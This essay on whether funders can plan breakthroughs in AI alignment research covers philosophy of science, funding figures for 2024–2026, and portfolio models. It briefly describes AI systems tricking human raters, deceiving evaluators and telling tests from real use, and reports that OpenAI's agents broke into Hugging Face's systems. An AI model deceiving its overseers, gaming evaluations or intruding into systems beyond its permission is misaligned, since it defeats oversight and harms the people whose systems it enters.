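# Can funders plan for breakthroughs in AI alignment research?

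## What it would mean to plan a breakthrough in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of it is experimental work on large language models, though theoretical computer scientists, economists and cognitive scientists also contribute. Governments, foundations and AI companies pay for it, and funding from outside the companies grew several-fold between 2024 and 2026. Many of these funders hope for major advances within a few years, and some have set up programmes to produce them. The question of whether anyone can deliberately produce a major advance is much older than these programmes.

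### Supervising work that the supervisor cannot check

A typical problem in alignment research is how to train AI systems on work that people can't reliably judge. Developers train today's chatbots and coding agents partly on human feedback. People compare or score a system's outputs, and training adjusts the system towards outputs that score higher. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. A rater with one afternoon to review 40,000 lines of code can judge whether the code looks right, but not reliably whether it is right. Training on her scores then pushes the system towards code that looks right, and the gap between looking right and being right is likely to widen as the system becomes better at the job than she is.

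In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for work on technical AI safety, Coefficient Giving described the danger as AI systems tricking their raters into giving them scores they do not deserve. It added that most techniques for keeping AI safe rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. Researchers have proposed remedies such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hope the judge can follow an argument about a flaw she would never have found herself. Coefficient was "far from confident" that any existing technique would hold up for AI well beyond human level.

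### Why "breakthrough" is a verdict given afterwards

A breakthrough here means a result that the field later judges to have changed which problems it works on or which methods it uses. A working answer to the rater's problem would be an obvious candidate. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses the word in much the same sense when it discusses breakthroughs that "change the shape of the alignment problem". Most research is ordinary work, which extends, tests or applies accepted methods without aiming to overturn them. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn called this "normal science".

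On this definition, whether a result is a breakthrough depends on what other researchers do next, which nobody knows when the paper comes out. A team might publish a new way of running debates in 2027, with a correct proof and good experiments on small models. The paper would be a breakthrough if, by 2030, the main AI companies trained with the method and students no longer learned the older ones. The same paper would be a minor result if the method failed on larger models.

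The three years in the happier version of the story are the recognition lag, the time between a result's appearance and the field's acceptance that it was a breakthrough. A funder deciding whether to renew a two-year programme has to choose before that acceptance comes, and so relies on signals such as publications, reviewers' opinions or a benchmark score. The lag can be short where a field agreed beforehand on what would settle a question, as mathematicians do with a famous conjecture. Even then, experts can at first confirm only that the proof is correct, and it takes longer to find out whether it changes what they work on.

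### Four things a funder could plan

People who disagree about whether funders can plan breakthroughs often have different plans in mind. There are at least four.

A funder can plan a particular result by naming it, setting a date and paying for the work. The result might be a training method that lets non-experts catch nine in ten of a stronger system's errors. This kind of planning requires someone to know enough about the result to describe it before it exists, and the result they describe has to matter to the field once it is achieved.

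Planning a research direction takes less foresight. The funder chooses an area, such as the study of a model's internal computations, and leaves open what researchers will find there. Coefficient did this in its 2025 call, which listed 21 research areas and starred the favourites. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. It also set a high bar for applications under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", the entry that most resembles a search for a breakthrough. A funder that plans directions is betting that it can identify productive areas at least as well as researchers who choose for themselves.

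A funder that is unsure of every research direction can still plan a portfolio, a set of projects chosen for their combined chance of success and not only for their individual merit. If ten independent projects each have a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But the projects are correlated bets if they all rest on one assumption, such as that a model's written reasoning shows how it really reached its answer. In the extreme case, where they all succeed or all fail together, the chance is only 10%. The funder therefore needs to know which projects share an assumption, even if it doesn't know which direction is right, and applicants seldom state their assumptions.

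The most modest plan covers only the conditions of work: who is in the field, how long they have before they must show results, and how much computing power they can use. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's account of its grants in 2026, reports that the funder approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The money helps bring able people to the field, and what they find is up to them. Some would say that this is no longer planning a breakthrough, since the funder could do everything right and still have no results by a deadline.

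### The instruments

Funders have a few ways to carry out these plans. A project grant pays for a specified piece of work, usually with a fixed term and stated outputs; in Coefficient's call, single projects typically ran for six months to two years. A person-based grant gives a researcher money to use at their discretion, usually for longer. Some schemes have features of both. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI selects fellows for their research ability, technical judgment and capacity to carry work through. But the fellowship is closer to a project grant, because it lasts under five months and OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output at the end.

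Funders also differ in how much of the agenda they set. In an open call, researchers propose the projects and reviewers choose among them. In a directed programme, the funder sets the goal and chooses projects to meet it or steers them towards it. Coefficient's call mixed the two, since researchers wrote the proposals but the funder had already ranked the topics.

An ARPA-style programme, named after the American defence research agency, is a time-limited directed programme whose manager has wide power to start, change and stop projects. The British agency ARIA runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists teams of experts in subjects such as category theory and formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets its specification). An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for whoever reaches a stated goal. The funder pays nothing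 for failed attempts, but must be able to state the goal and recognise when someone has reached it.

### Who pays in late 2026

AI companies fund their own alignment teams from their general budgets. There seems to be no reliable public total for this spending, which leaves a large gap in any estimate of the field's size.

Outside the companies, the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people, and starting organisations). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution,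 a new organisation for rigorous alignment research.

Public funding is smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, created a fund called the Alignment Project. It pools over £27 million (about $36 million) from governments, companies and philanthropies, including $7.5 million from OpenAI.

For the other foundations the best overview is the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026. Many of its figures are best guesses, and they cover AI safety broadly, including policy work that is not alignment research. These are its larger entries:

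| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Matches Coefficient's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | First-half growth in the total on its website, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Guess from $130M granted so far and a planned $1B across all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A job advertisement |
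| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range of $20–40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate; no published total for its 2026 call |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Not stated |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 column. Some of that money appears twice because the funders also give through one another. The $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is well above Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, perhaps because the digest also counts policy grants. The totals are probably still the right order of magnitude.

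More than half of the total comes from one organisation, Coefficient, so a blind spot there affects a large share of the projects at once. This makes the field as a whole less like a diversified portfolio. Recipients do combine funders, but Coefficient may still be one of them. The research non-profit FAR.AI listed Coefficient among its principal supporters, alongside Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

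The two largest pools of possible new money are also the hardest to count. One belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation gave only about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", the alignment of systems far more capable than people. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on a tax filing that the New York Times obtained.

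Those sums cover every cause the foundation supports. AI resilience is one of its three priority programmes. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the safety of AI models as one of four areas within that programme, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026, which may raise alignment's standing there. It is unclear how much of the billion goes to alignment.

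The other pool belongs to Anthropic and its staff. Anthropic went public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and matches its employees' gifts of equity. Little of this money can be donated soon, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same money, and neither the founders' pledge nor the company's fund specifies a share for alignment.

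### What sets alignment apart for a funder

A foundation that supports basic biology can wait fifteen years for a result and still call it a success, but alignment funders may not have that long. Coefficient says a main reason it moves quickly is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. It is uncertain about this, and only one of its teams plans solely for that case, while the others hedge across longer timelines. If the short forecast is right, a method whose value the field recognizes only in 2035 will be of little use. Someone has to notice the result, test it and build it into the training of new models before transformative AI arrives, so slow recognition does more damage than it would in other fields. If the forecast is wrong, haste can still do harm. Coefficient approved the Tsimerman grant 12 days after the first conversation, which leaves little time for outside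 opinion.

The field is only sometimes short of money. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 forum post based on conversations with grantmakers, reports that funders had for years had more money than people or projects worth funding, then ran short within a month or two. Some of those who replied attributed the change to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money had drawn many newcomers into the field. By 2026 the field was short of people again. Coefficient now sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its own staff's time is the main limit on what it can do. A funder that triples its budget in a year can't triple the number of experienced alignment researchers as quickly, and training newcomers takes time that those researchers would otherwise spend on research.

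Some experiments also require access to frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, and the companies that build them decide who can study their internals. An outside funder can pay for computing time and ordinary use of released products, but it cannot buy a company's training data, source code or half-trained models unless the company agrees. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators "deep access" to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It did so under political pressure after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Fellows in OpenAI's own safety fellowship, however, receive credits for its public interface but no internal access, Help Net Security reported. Limited access hinders theoretical work much less, and OpenAI concedes that companies have no lasting advantage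 in many kinds of useful inquiry. Outside money may therefore drift towards theory because outsiders can do it, whether or not it leads to breakthroughs.

Alignment researchers also have no agreed measure of success. In the discussion under the 2023 post, one participant compared the field with cancer research, where even a lot of weak research does limited harm because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help. Alignment has no equivalent of clinical trials, since a model that behaves well in every test may be aligned or may have learned to tell tests from real use. The same participant predicted that a flood of public money would fill the field with researchers who set their own standards of success and met them. Another replied that the danger came from the amount of money and the difficulty of the problem, regardless of who was paying, and that a field with fewer researchers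 than linguistics was nowhere near having too much money.

Neither of them had data, and funding has grown since. A third participant estimated that Open Philanthropy spent a little over $70 million on AI safety in 2022, against the $1 billion that its successor, Coefficient, expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient offers its dollar totals as a proxy for how many good opportunities it is finding, but they measure funding rather than research results. A grantmaker trying to judge those results from a progress report has much the same difficulty as the rater with 40,000 lines of code.

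## The argument that discovery cannot be directed

The sceptical case against planning breakthroughs runs roughly as follows:

1. Fields recognise breakthroughs late, often years after the work appears.
2. Breakthroughs grow out of ordinary work that had some other aim.
3. A funder therefore can't tell which proposals will lead to one.
4. Programmes that aim at breakthroughs therefore waste money, or do harm by starving the ordinary work.

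This argument combines ideas from several writers. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that scientific revolutions depend on long stretches of ordinary work. The philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody can predict future knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that science advances only when scientists choose their own problems. Cooper and Licato applied Kuhn's ideas to AI research funding in *Transformative research focus considered harmful* (AI Magazine, 2022).

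### How late recognition comes

Copernicus published his sun-centred model of the planets in 1543, and Kuhn estimated that the revolution it began took about 250 years. Astronomers had good reasons to hesitate to accept it, as Cooper and Licato recount. The simple version of the model, with seven circles, "does not work", Kuhn wrote, and the older Earth-centred model had centuries of adjustments behind it. A funder in 1550 who compared the two models' predictions would have had no clear reason to back Copernicus.

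Other ideas were accepted sooner. Polanyi dated the final acceptance of quantum theory to 1911, eleven years after Max Planck proposed it. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one slow and one fast example from machine learning. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, appeared in 1997 and attracted little notice for about a decade while most of the field preferred a rival method, but it later powered voice assistants. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes, appeared in 2014. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

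How long a breakthrough seems to take depends on when you start counting. In 2012 a neural network running on graphics chips labelled photographs far better than its rivals in a shared test called ImageNet, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks. The idea was decades old by then, but the shared test made this new demonstration of it hard to dispute.

Late recognition is common but not universal. Even if a funder has to decide on renewal before the value of the work is known, its initial choice may still have been better than random. Stories about neglected geniuses can't settle whether it was, because people retell the cases in which everyone was wrong.

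### Whether breakthroughs grow out of ordinary work

Kuhn gave his lecture "The Essential Tension" at a conference in Utah on identifying creative scientists. He surprised the audience by warning against too much enthusiasm for divergent thinking, the readiness to reject accepted views and try new ones. Most scientists, including the great ones, spend most of their time on convergent, or ordinary, work.

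In Kuhn's account, once a field agrees on a theory, its members can stop arguing about foundations and work out what the theory implies in detail. The detailed theory makes precise predictions, and when some of them fail, researchers notice, as they never would with only a vague theory. These failures, or anomalies, show researchers where the theory is wrong and what a better one would have to explain. In a mature science, Kuhn said, new theories begin with "the recognition that something has gone wrong with existing knowledge and beliefs".

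Cooper and Licato draw on Kuhn to describe three kinds of ordinary research that have led to larger changes. Some researchers try to explain odd results within the accepted theory. Others apply a standard method to a new problem, as Darwin did when he brought geologists' ways of dating rock to biology. Others collect data for years, as the astronomer Tycho Brahe did. Cooper and Licato also answer the objection that some breakthroughs come by luck, such as the discovery of DNA's structure through a chance encounter with Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photograph. They reply that Franklin could take the photograph because she had gradually improved an existing technique, and that a viewer who didn't know the relevant theories might have mistaken it for a picture of a vinyl record.

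These examples are good evidence that breakthroughs need ordinary work, but they give a funder little help in deciding which ordinary work to pay for, since most of it leads to no revolution. Scholars also disagree about whether any revolution has strictly fitted Kuhn's account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*.

Lotfi and colleagues describe a different route, which they call exaptation, the biologists' term for a trait that evolved for one function and later served another. Their best example is the algorithm that trains today's neural networks, which also came from ordinary work, but in fields outside machine learning. Its mathematical core appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied the technique to neural networks in a 1974 thesis in the behavioural sciences,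 while trying to model political forecasting. Machine learning researchers adopted it widely only after 1986.

A funder who accepts both accounts must still decide how to divide a fixed budget between two strategies. Kuhn's mechanism is a reason to pay many people to push the leading approach until it fails, while exaptation is a reason to sustain several small communities, including some whose methods look uncompetitive.

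### Whether alignment is the kind of field Kuhn described

Kuhn was writing about mature sciences, in which researchers share a theory and agree on what counts as a solution. He called this shared framework a paradigm. Lotfi and colleagues treat alignment as pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no paradigm yet. They point out that researchers have no single accepted definition of alignment, safety or interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs).

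Many alignment researchers train models on human feedback, run similar tests on the same few models and extend one another's methods, which looks a lot like what Thomas Kuhn called normal science. But they seem to lack a theory precise enough for its failures to be informative. An astronomer who finds a planet slightly out of position knows that something is wrong because theory predicted where it should be, whereas an alignment researcher who finds that a model deceives its raters in 3% of tests has no predicted rate to compare with that result.

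If this is right, alignment has shared tools without a shared theory, and Kuhn's mechanism works only weakly there. More ordinary work would produce more findings, but not necessarily anomalies that point to a better theory. That weakens the sceptic's advice to fund ordinary work and wait. It doesn't help the planner much either, because Kuhn thought a field gets its first paradigm from an achievement striking enough to draw people away from rival schools, and a funder can't simply commission one.

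### Whether anyone can choose in advance

Popper's argument was about history, and his main target was Marxism. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review in Partisan Review, summarised the reasoning of *The Poverty of Historicism*, which was published as a book in 1957. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. His reason for thinking the growth of knowledge unpredictable was logical, since anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it.

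Popper's argument is hard to fault, but it rules out less than it seems to. Mathematicians know what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish, though nobody has one. Similarly, a funder can ask for a method that lets non-experts catch a stronger system's errors without knowing how the method will work. The argument applies fully only to breakthroughs that change the question, because nobody can name those even as goals. It applies less to choosing a research direction, and hardly at all to setting the conditions in which researchers work.

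Polanyi argued that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill". He compared scientists to a group trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If the organiser divides the pieces equally and each helper works alone, few of anyone's pieces will fit together. Giving each helper a copy of the whole set would work only a little better. The group finishes fastest when everyone works in sight of the others and, whenever one helper places a piece, the rest look for the next step it makes possible. If a single authority told the helpers what to do, the group would be only as capable as that one person.

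The jigsaw analogy for undirected research assumes that every helper can see the board and tell whether a piece fits. Scientists who publish freely in a field with settled standards come close to meeting these conditions. Alignment researchers are further from meeting them, because AI companies keep some results and most of their models' internals private, and researchers often disagree about whether a result fits. But a central director would have the same trouble. A funder who accepts the analogy would probably do better to pay for openness and better tests than to assign research tasks.

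Polanyi also used an anecdote to argue that the practical uses of research can't be predicted. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on the BBC's Brains Trust, where someone asked about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. If two learned men couldn't foresee this in 1945, Polanyi reasoned, Einstein certainly couldn't when he began his work half a century earlier.

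Michael Polanyi argued that Einstein could not have foreseen the technical uses of relativity when he began work on it, and he was surely right. But when Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked about such uses on the BBC in January 1945, and could think of none, thousands of people in the Manhattan Project, a directed programme, were already building the atomic bomb. An application that was unforeseeable in 1905 had become one that a government could set out to build by the early 1940s. Foresight seems to improve as a result comes closer, so it would help a funder to estimate how far away the result is.

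### The mid-century debate over planning

Polanyi was arguing against a movement whose best-known advocate was J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal argued that British science was underfunded and badly coordinated, and that industry and the military already steered much of it. He wanted far more money for science and a plan that served human needs, and he looked to the Soviet Union as an example. He accepted that nobody could foresee discoveries, and asked for plans flexible enough to change in response to them.

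The movement had real support. Polanyi recalled that the Association of Scientific Workers filled a large London hall for a meeting in January 1943. Many of the country's most distinguished scientists attended, and those present resolved that research would no longer be an end in itself.

Bernal's strongest point is that research without a public plan is still directed, because whoever pays for it will set the priorities if nobody else does. In alignment, that would often be an AI company with products to sell. His weakest point is the Soviet example. According to Polanyi, the Soviet state stopped genetics research for twenty-five years. He wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

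Polanyi cited an episode from 1945 as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science through scientists' own choices. The University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to British universities, asked the Royal Society to list subjects that deserved preference because universities were neglecting them. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities a letter with seven main recommendations. One was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody ever brought it to Polanyi's attention, although he was a professor of physical chemistry at Manchester. This is a single case, chosen and described by an opponent of planning. The letter also seems to have carried neither money nor authority, which makes it a poor test of what funders can achieve with a budget.

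Polanyi's position allowed for more planning than his slogans suggest. He wanted grants to go to the "growing points of science" and away from exhausted fields, with preference for the most promising scientists and subjects, which is a way of choosing directions. He insisted that scientific opinion should make the choice, so his disagreement with people like Bernal was partly about who decides. He also excluded from his argument the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories, where directed work was most common.

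The American arrangement for funding science came from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run the country's wartime research. In his 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, he proposed that the government pay for basic research in universities, with stable funding over several years. The universities would keep control of methods and staff, and scientists would follow their own curiosity. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, after a long dispute over how much control elected officials should have.

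Bush had just overseen some of the most successful directed research in history, so his case for freedom did not assume that direction always fails. He thought that wartime projects had drawn on a stock of basic knowledge that peacetime science had to replenish. His plan still included some direction, because the foundation he proposed had separate divisions for medicine, natural science and defence, and someone would have to divide the money among them. Bush planned the conditions of work and the broad division of funding between fields, but did not plan particular results.

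A funder that wants to favour some directions needs only modest foresight. Suppose each project in one area has a 2% chance of leading to a breakthrough and each project in another has a 0.5% chance. A single project in either area will almost certainly fail. But if the projects are independent, 100 of them in the better area have about an 87% chance of at least one success, against 39% in the other. The funder has to rank the two areas correctly, but does not need to know which project will succeed or what it will find. The research on reviewers that Cooper and Licato cite is discouraging about whether experts can produce such rankings.

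### What happens when funders ask for breakthroughs

Bush's foundation later asked for breakthroughs more openly. By 2022 it required reviewers to consider how far every proposal explored "creative, original, or potentially transformative concepts". Cooper and Licato found similar language across American science agencies. In one call for proposals, the office that funds AI research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went further and excluded work that mainly produces "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of the art". Cooper and Licato write that many AI researchers can point to a proposal that reviewers rejected as insufficiently transformative.

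Such a rule can do harm even if reviewers cannot tell which projects will lead to breakthroughs, because they can easily recognise ordinary work. A plan to collect data for ten years looks incremental to anyone. In alignment, the rule might harm a team that wants to run the same deception tests on every new model for five years, even though anomalies would show up in that kind of record.

Applicants also adapt to what reviewers want. Cooper and Licato describe research on cognitive architectures, computer models of the whole human mind, which need decades of patient comparison with findings from psychology. Researchers in this field routinely give each slight variation a catchy new name, perhaps to persuade reviewers that it is fundamentally new. The ordinary work seems to have continued under these names, which is less harmful than losing its funding, but the field now has so many named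 architectures that it is almost impossible to work out how they relate.

Cooper and Licato describe a plausible mechanism but don't count the good projects that funders turned away. They blame the agencies for the lack of a count. In 2007 an NSF report recommended treating a new initiative for transformative research as an experiment, but almost fifteen years later outsiders could not tell whether it had worked. AI also advanced very quickly in those years, which is some evidence against the view that funders' choices did severe damage, although companies paid for much of that progress.

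Lotfi and colleagues instead see the harm in the field's reliance on benchmarks, standard tests that let researchers compare systems by score. A new approach usually scores badly at first because it has to compete with methods that researchers have tuned for years. Researchers tried neural networks for translation in the 1990s, but an older statistical approach dominated the benchmarks until there was enough computing power and data for neural networks to work well. Lotfi and colleagues call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation tax". An idea that isn't useful yet can become useful later only if someone keeps working on it.

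They think the tax is heavier in alignment. Whether a photograph shows a bird has a right answer, but people must decide through argument what counts as aligned or safe. If the field settles on a score too early, it will make progress towards whatever that score measures. This seems right for questions about whose values a system should follow. It is less convincing for the rater with 40,000 lines of code, because whether the code works does have a right answer, and her difficulty is finding it.

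The paper concedes that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost because of benchmarks. All its examples, including the LSTM, are ideas that survived, so they show more clearly that benchmarks can delay ideas than that benchmarks can eliminate them. The paper compares the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will turn out to matter. This is a reasonable argument for funding some research as insurance, but it doesn't establish how much to fund.

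A badly chosen goal can also do damage. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that focusing on artificial general intelligence, a highly contested idea, makes it harder for the field to choose effective goals. One trap they identify is an illusion of consensus. A programme to "solve alignment" could create the same illusion if its funder wanted models that follow instructions and its researchers wanted models that refuse harmful instructions.

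These critics still want funders to pursue breakthroughs, but by planning research conditions and portfolios instead of specific discoveries. Lotfi and colleagues want longer-term funding, conferences that accept papers under several scoring rules, and some random selection among submissions of nearly equal merit. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* similarly argues for preserving a variety of technical approaches, partly because unusual combinations of ideas often lead to radical innovations.

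Cooper and Licato would keep the existing money for transformative research, but put it in separate programmes with specially trained reviewers. They would remove the criterion that research be transformative from all other programmes, and give ordinary work a much larger share of funding opportunities. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, which had a separate entry for moonshots, was already fairly close to this.

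## Mathematical models of funding research under uncertainty

Even a funder that can't tell which project will succeed has to decide how many to support, in what order, and how long to wait for results. Economists have modelled these choices since the 1950s, when the RAND Corporation studied how the US Air Force bought new aircraft. Their models leave out much of what makes research difficult, but they can help a funder work out which facts it most needs to know.

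### Several approaches at once

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example that the RAND economist Richard Nelson published in 1961, in which the air force is developing a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. A good design then needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building two at once adds $10 million but raises the chance of at least one good design to 64%, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three prototypes is better than building two.

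Duplication saves money here because prototypes cost little compared with the work that follows. According to RAND's summary, Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommends parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little. Alignment research seems to fit all three conditions, since researchers can try many methods cheaply on small models. But Nelson also assumed that a prototype reveals whether the design is good. A method for supervising AI systems can work on a small model and fail on a more capable one, and a funder gains less from running several small-model tests if they reveal little about how the methods will perform on more capable models.

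More generally, if N independent projects each have a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 20 projects that each have a 5% chance, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Doubling the number of projects to 40 raises it to 87%.

### Projects that share an assumption

Now suppose that all 20 projects assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it's true, each project has a 10% chance of success, and if it's false, they all fail. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 44%. Another 80 projects of the same kind would raise it only to about 50%, because they would also fail if the assumption is false. The funder would do better to keep to 20 projects and base half of them on an independent assumption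 that is equally likely to be true, which gives about 55%.

The table shows how much the arrangement matters. Each row has 20 projects, each with a 5% chance of success. Each assumption has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others.

| How the 20 projects are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| They all succeed or all fail together | 5% |
| All share one assumption | 44% |
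| Two groups of ten, each with its own assumption | 55% |
| Four groups of five, each with its own assumption | 60% |
| All independent | 64% |
| Rival answers to one question, exactly one of which is right | 100% |

A reviewer who scored the proposals one at a time would give the same scores in every row, and the expected number of successes is always one. In the upper rows, successes tend to occur together, and a second or third solution to the same problem adds little. The last row is an extreme version of a case that Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) mention in a footnote to *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. Basic research sometimes has only one right approach, so the failure of one project makes the others more likely to succeed.

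Dasgupta and Maskin also explain why researchers tend to choose similar projects. In their model, two teams compete, society benefits only from the better result, and the winner takes the whole reward. A team that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that one team will succeed where the other fails. Society gains from this, but part of the gain comes when the rival wins, and the team ignores that part. Unusual projects also cost more in the model, so both teams stay too close to conventional ones. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

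In alignment research, results other than the best one may also matter, because a company can use several safety methods together. But correlated failures still reduce the value of funding several methods. Two methods that each miss 10% of a system's errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. A funder could ask applicants which assumption, if false, would make their project fail, and group the proposals by their answers before comparing scores.

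### When a few results hold most of the value

Successful projects also differ in value. Economists often describe the value of innovations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The most valuable 1% of projects then account for a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of the total value, where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 2.33 is the point with 1% of the curve above it. This share is about 9% if σ is 1, 37% if σ is 2 and 75% if σ is 3.

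Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of commercial innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits, depending on the sample. If profits were lognormally distributed, those shares would imply a σ of roughly 1.2 to 2.8. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for alignment research, where even the unit of value is unclear.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, responded to skewed returns with what it called "hits-based giving". It was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, because it suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. Open Philanthropy (2017) compared this to venture capital, where an investor might make ten bets and accept that most will fail. Coefficient Giving argues that the approach may suit philanthropists even better than investors, because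 philanthropists don't need financial returns and can wait decades for results. It also thinks other funders neglect risky ideas, since governments answer to voters and companies to shareholders.

The arithmetic supports funding many projects, but it doesn't help a funder identify the most successful ones. A funder that chose 20 projects at random would have only an 18% chance of including one from the top 1%. A 90% chance of failure doesn't count in a project's favour either, since the project is a better choice than a certain one at the same cost only if its success would be worth more than ten times as much.

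It is also very hard to tell whether a hits-based funder chooses grants well. Suppose a funder makes ten independent grants, believes that each has a 10% chance of success, and sees all ten fail. Ten failures would happen 35% of the time if the funder were right, and 90% of the time if the true chance were only 1%, so they are weak evidence against its judgment. Scherer simulated 40 sets of 100 lognormal payoffs, with a σ of about 2.3. The best payoff in a set ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124. The average of all 4,000 payoffs was $7,032, about half the true mean implied by his formula. Even after a few hundred grants, a funder could easily mistake luck for skill, or the reverse.

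Venture capitalists at least find out what a company is worth when someone buys it. In *Breakthrough Fundamental Science* (2015), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy discussed the equivalent problem in biology. He thought demanding meaningful short-term measures of success could easily do more harm than good. He also suspected that averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that everyone finds respectable over those that some reviewers find extremely promising. These are good reasons to rely on expert judgment, but doing so leaves the experts unchecked for years.

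Hits-based giving has a further problem in alignment, because a lognormal value can't be negative and so can't represent a project that does harm. A failed company loses little more than its investors' money, but an alignment method that seems to work but doesn't might persuade a developer to release a dangerous system. The expected value of a risky alignment project has to include the possibility of such harm.

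### Which approach to try first

A funder that can wait for one project's result before paying for the next must also choose the order in which to fund them. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which Pandora opens boxes one at a time. Each box costs something to open and holds a prize of unknown value, and Pandora keeps only the best prize she finds.

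In his example, a firm is considering two technologies and will use only the better one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and takes two periods, with a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the firm should try omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3 and the best plan that begins with alpha is worth 55.9. If omega succeeds, the firm never has to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available.

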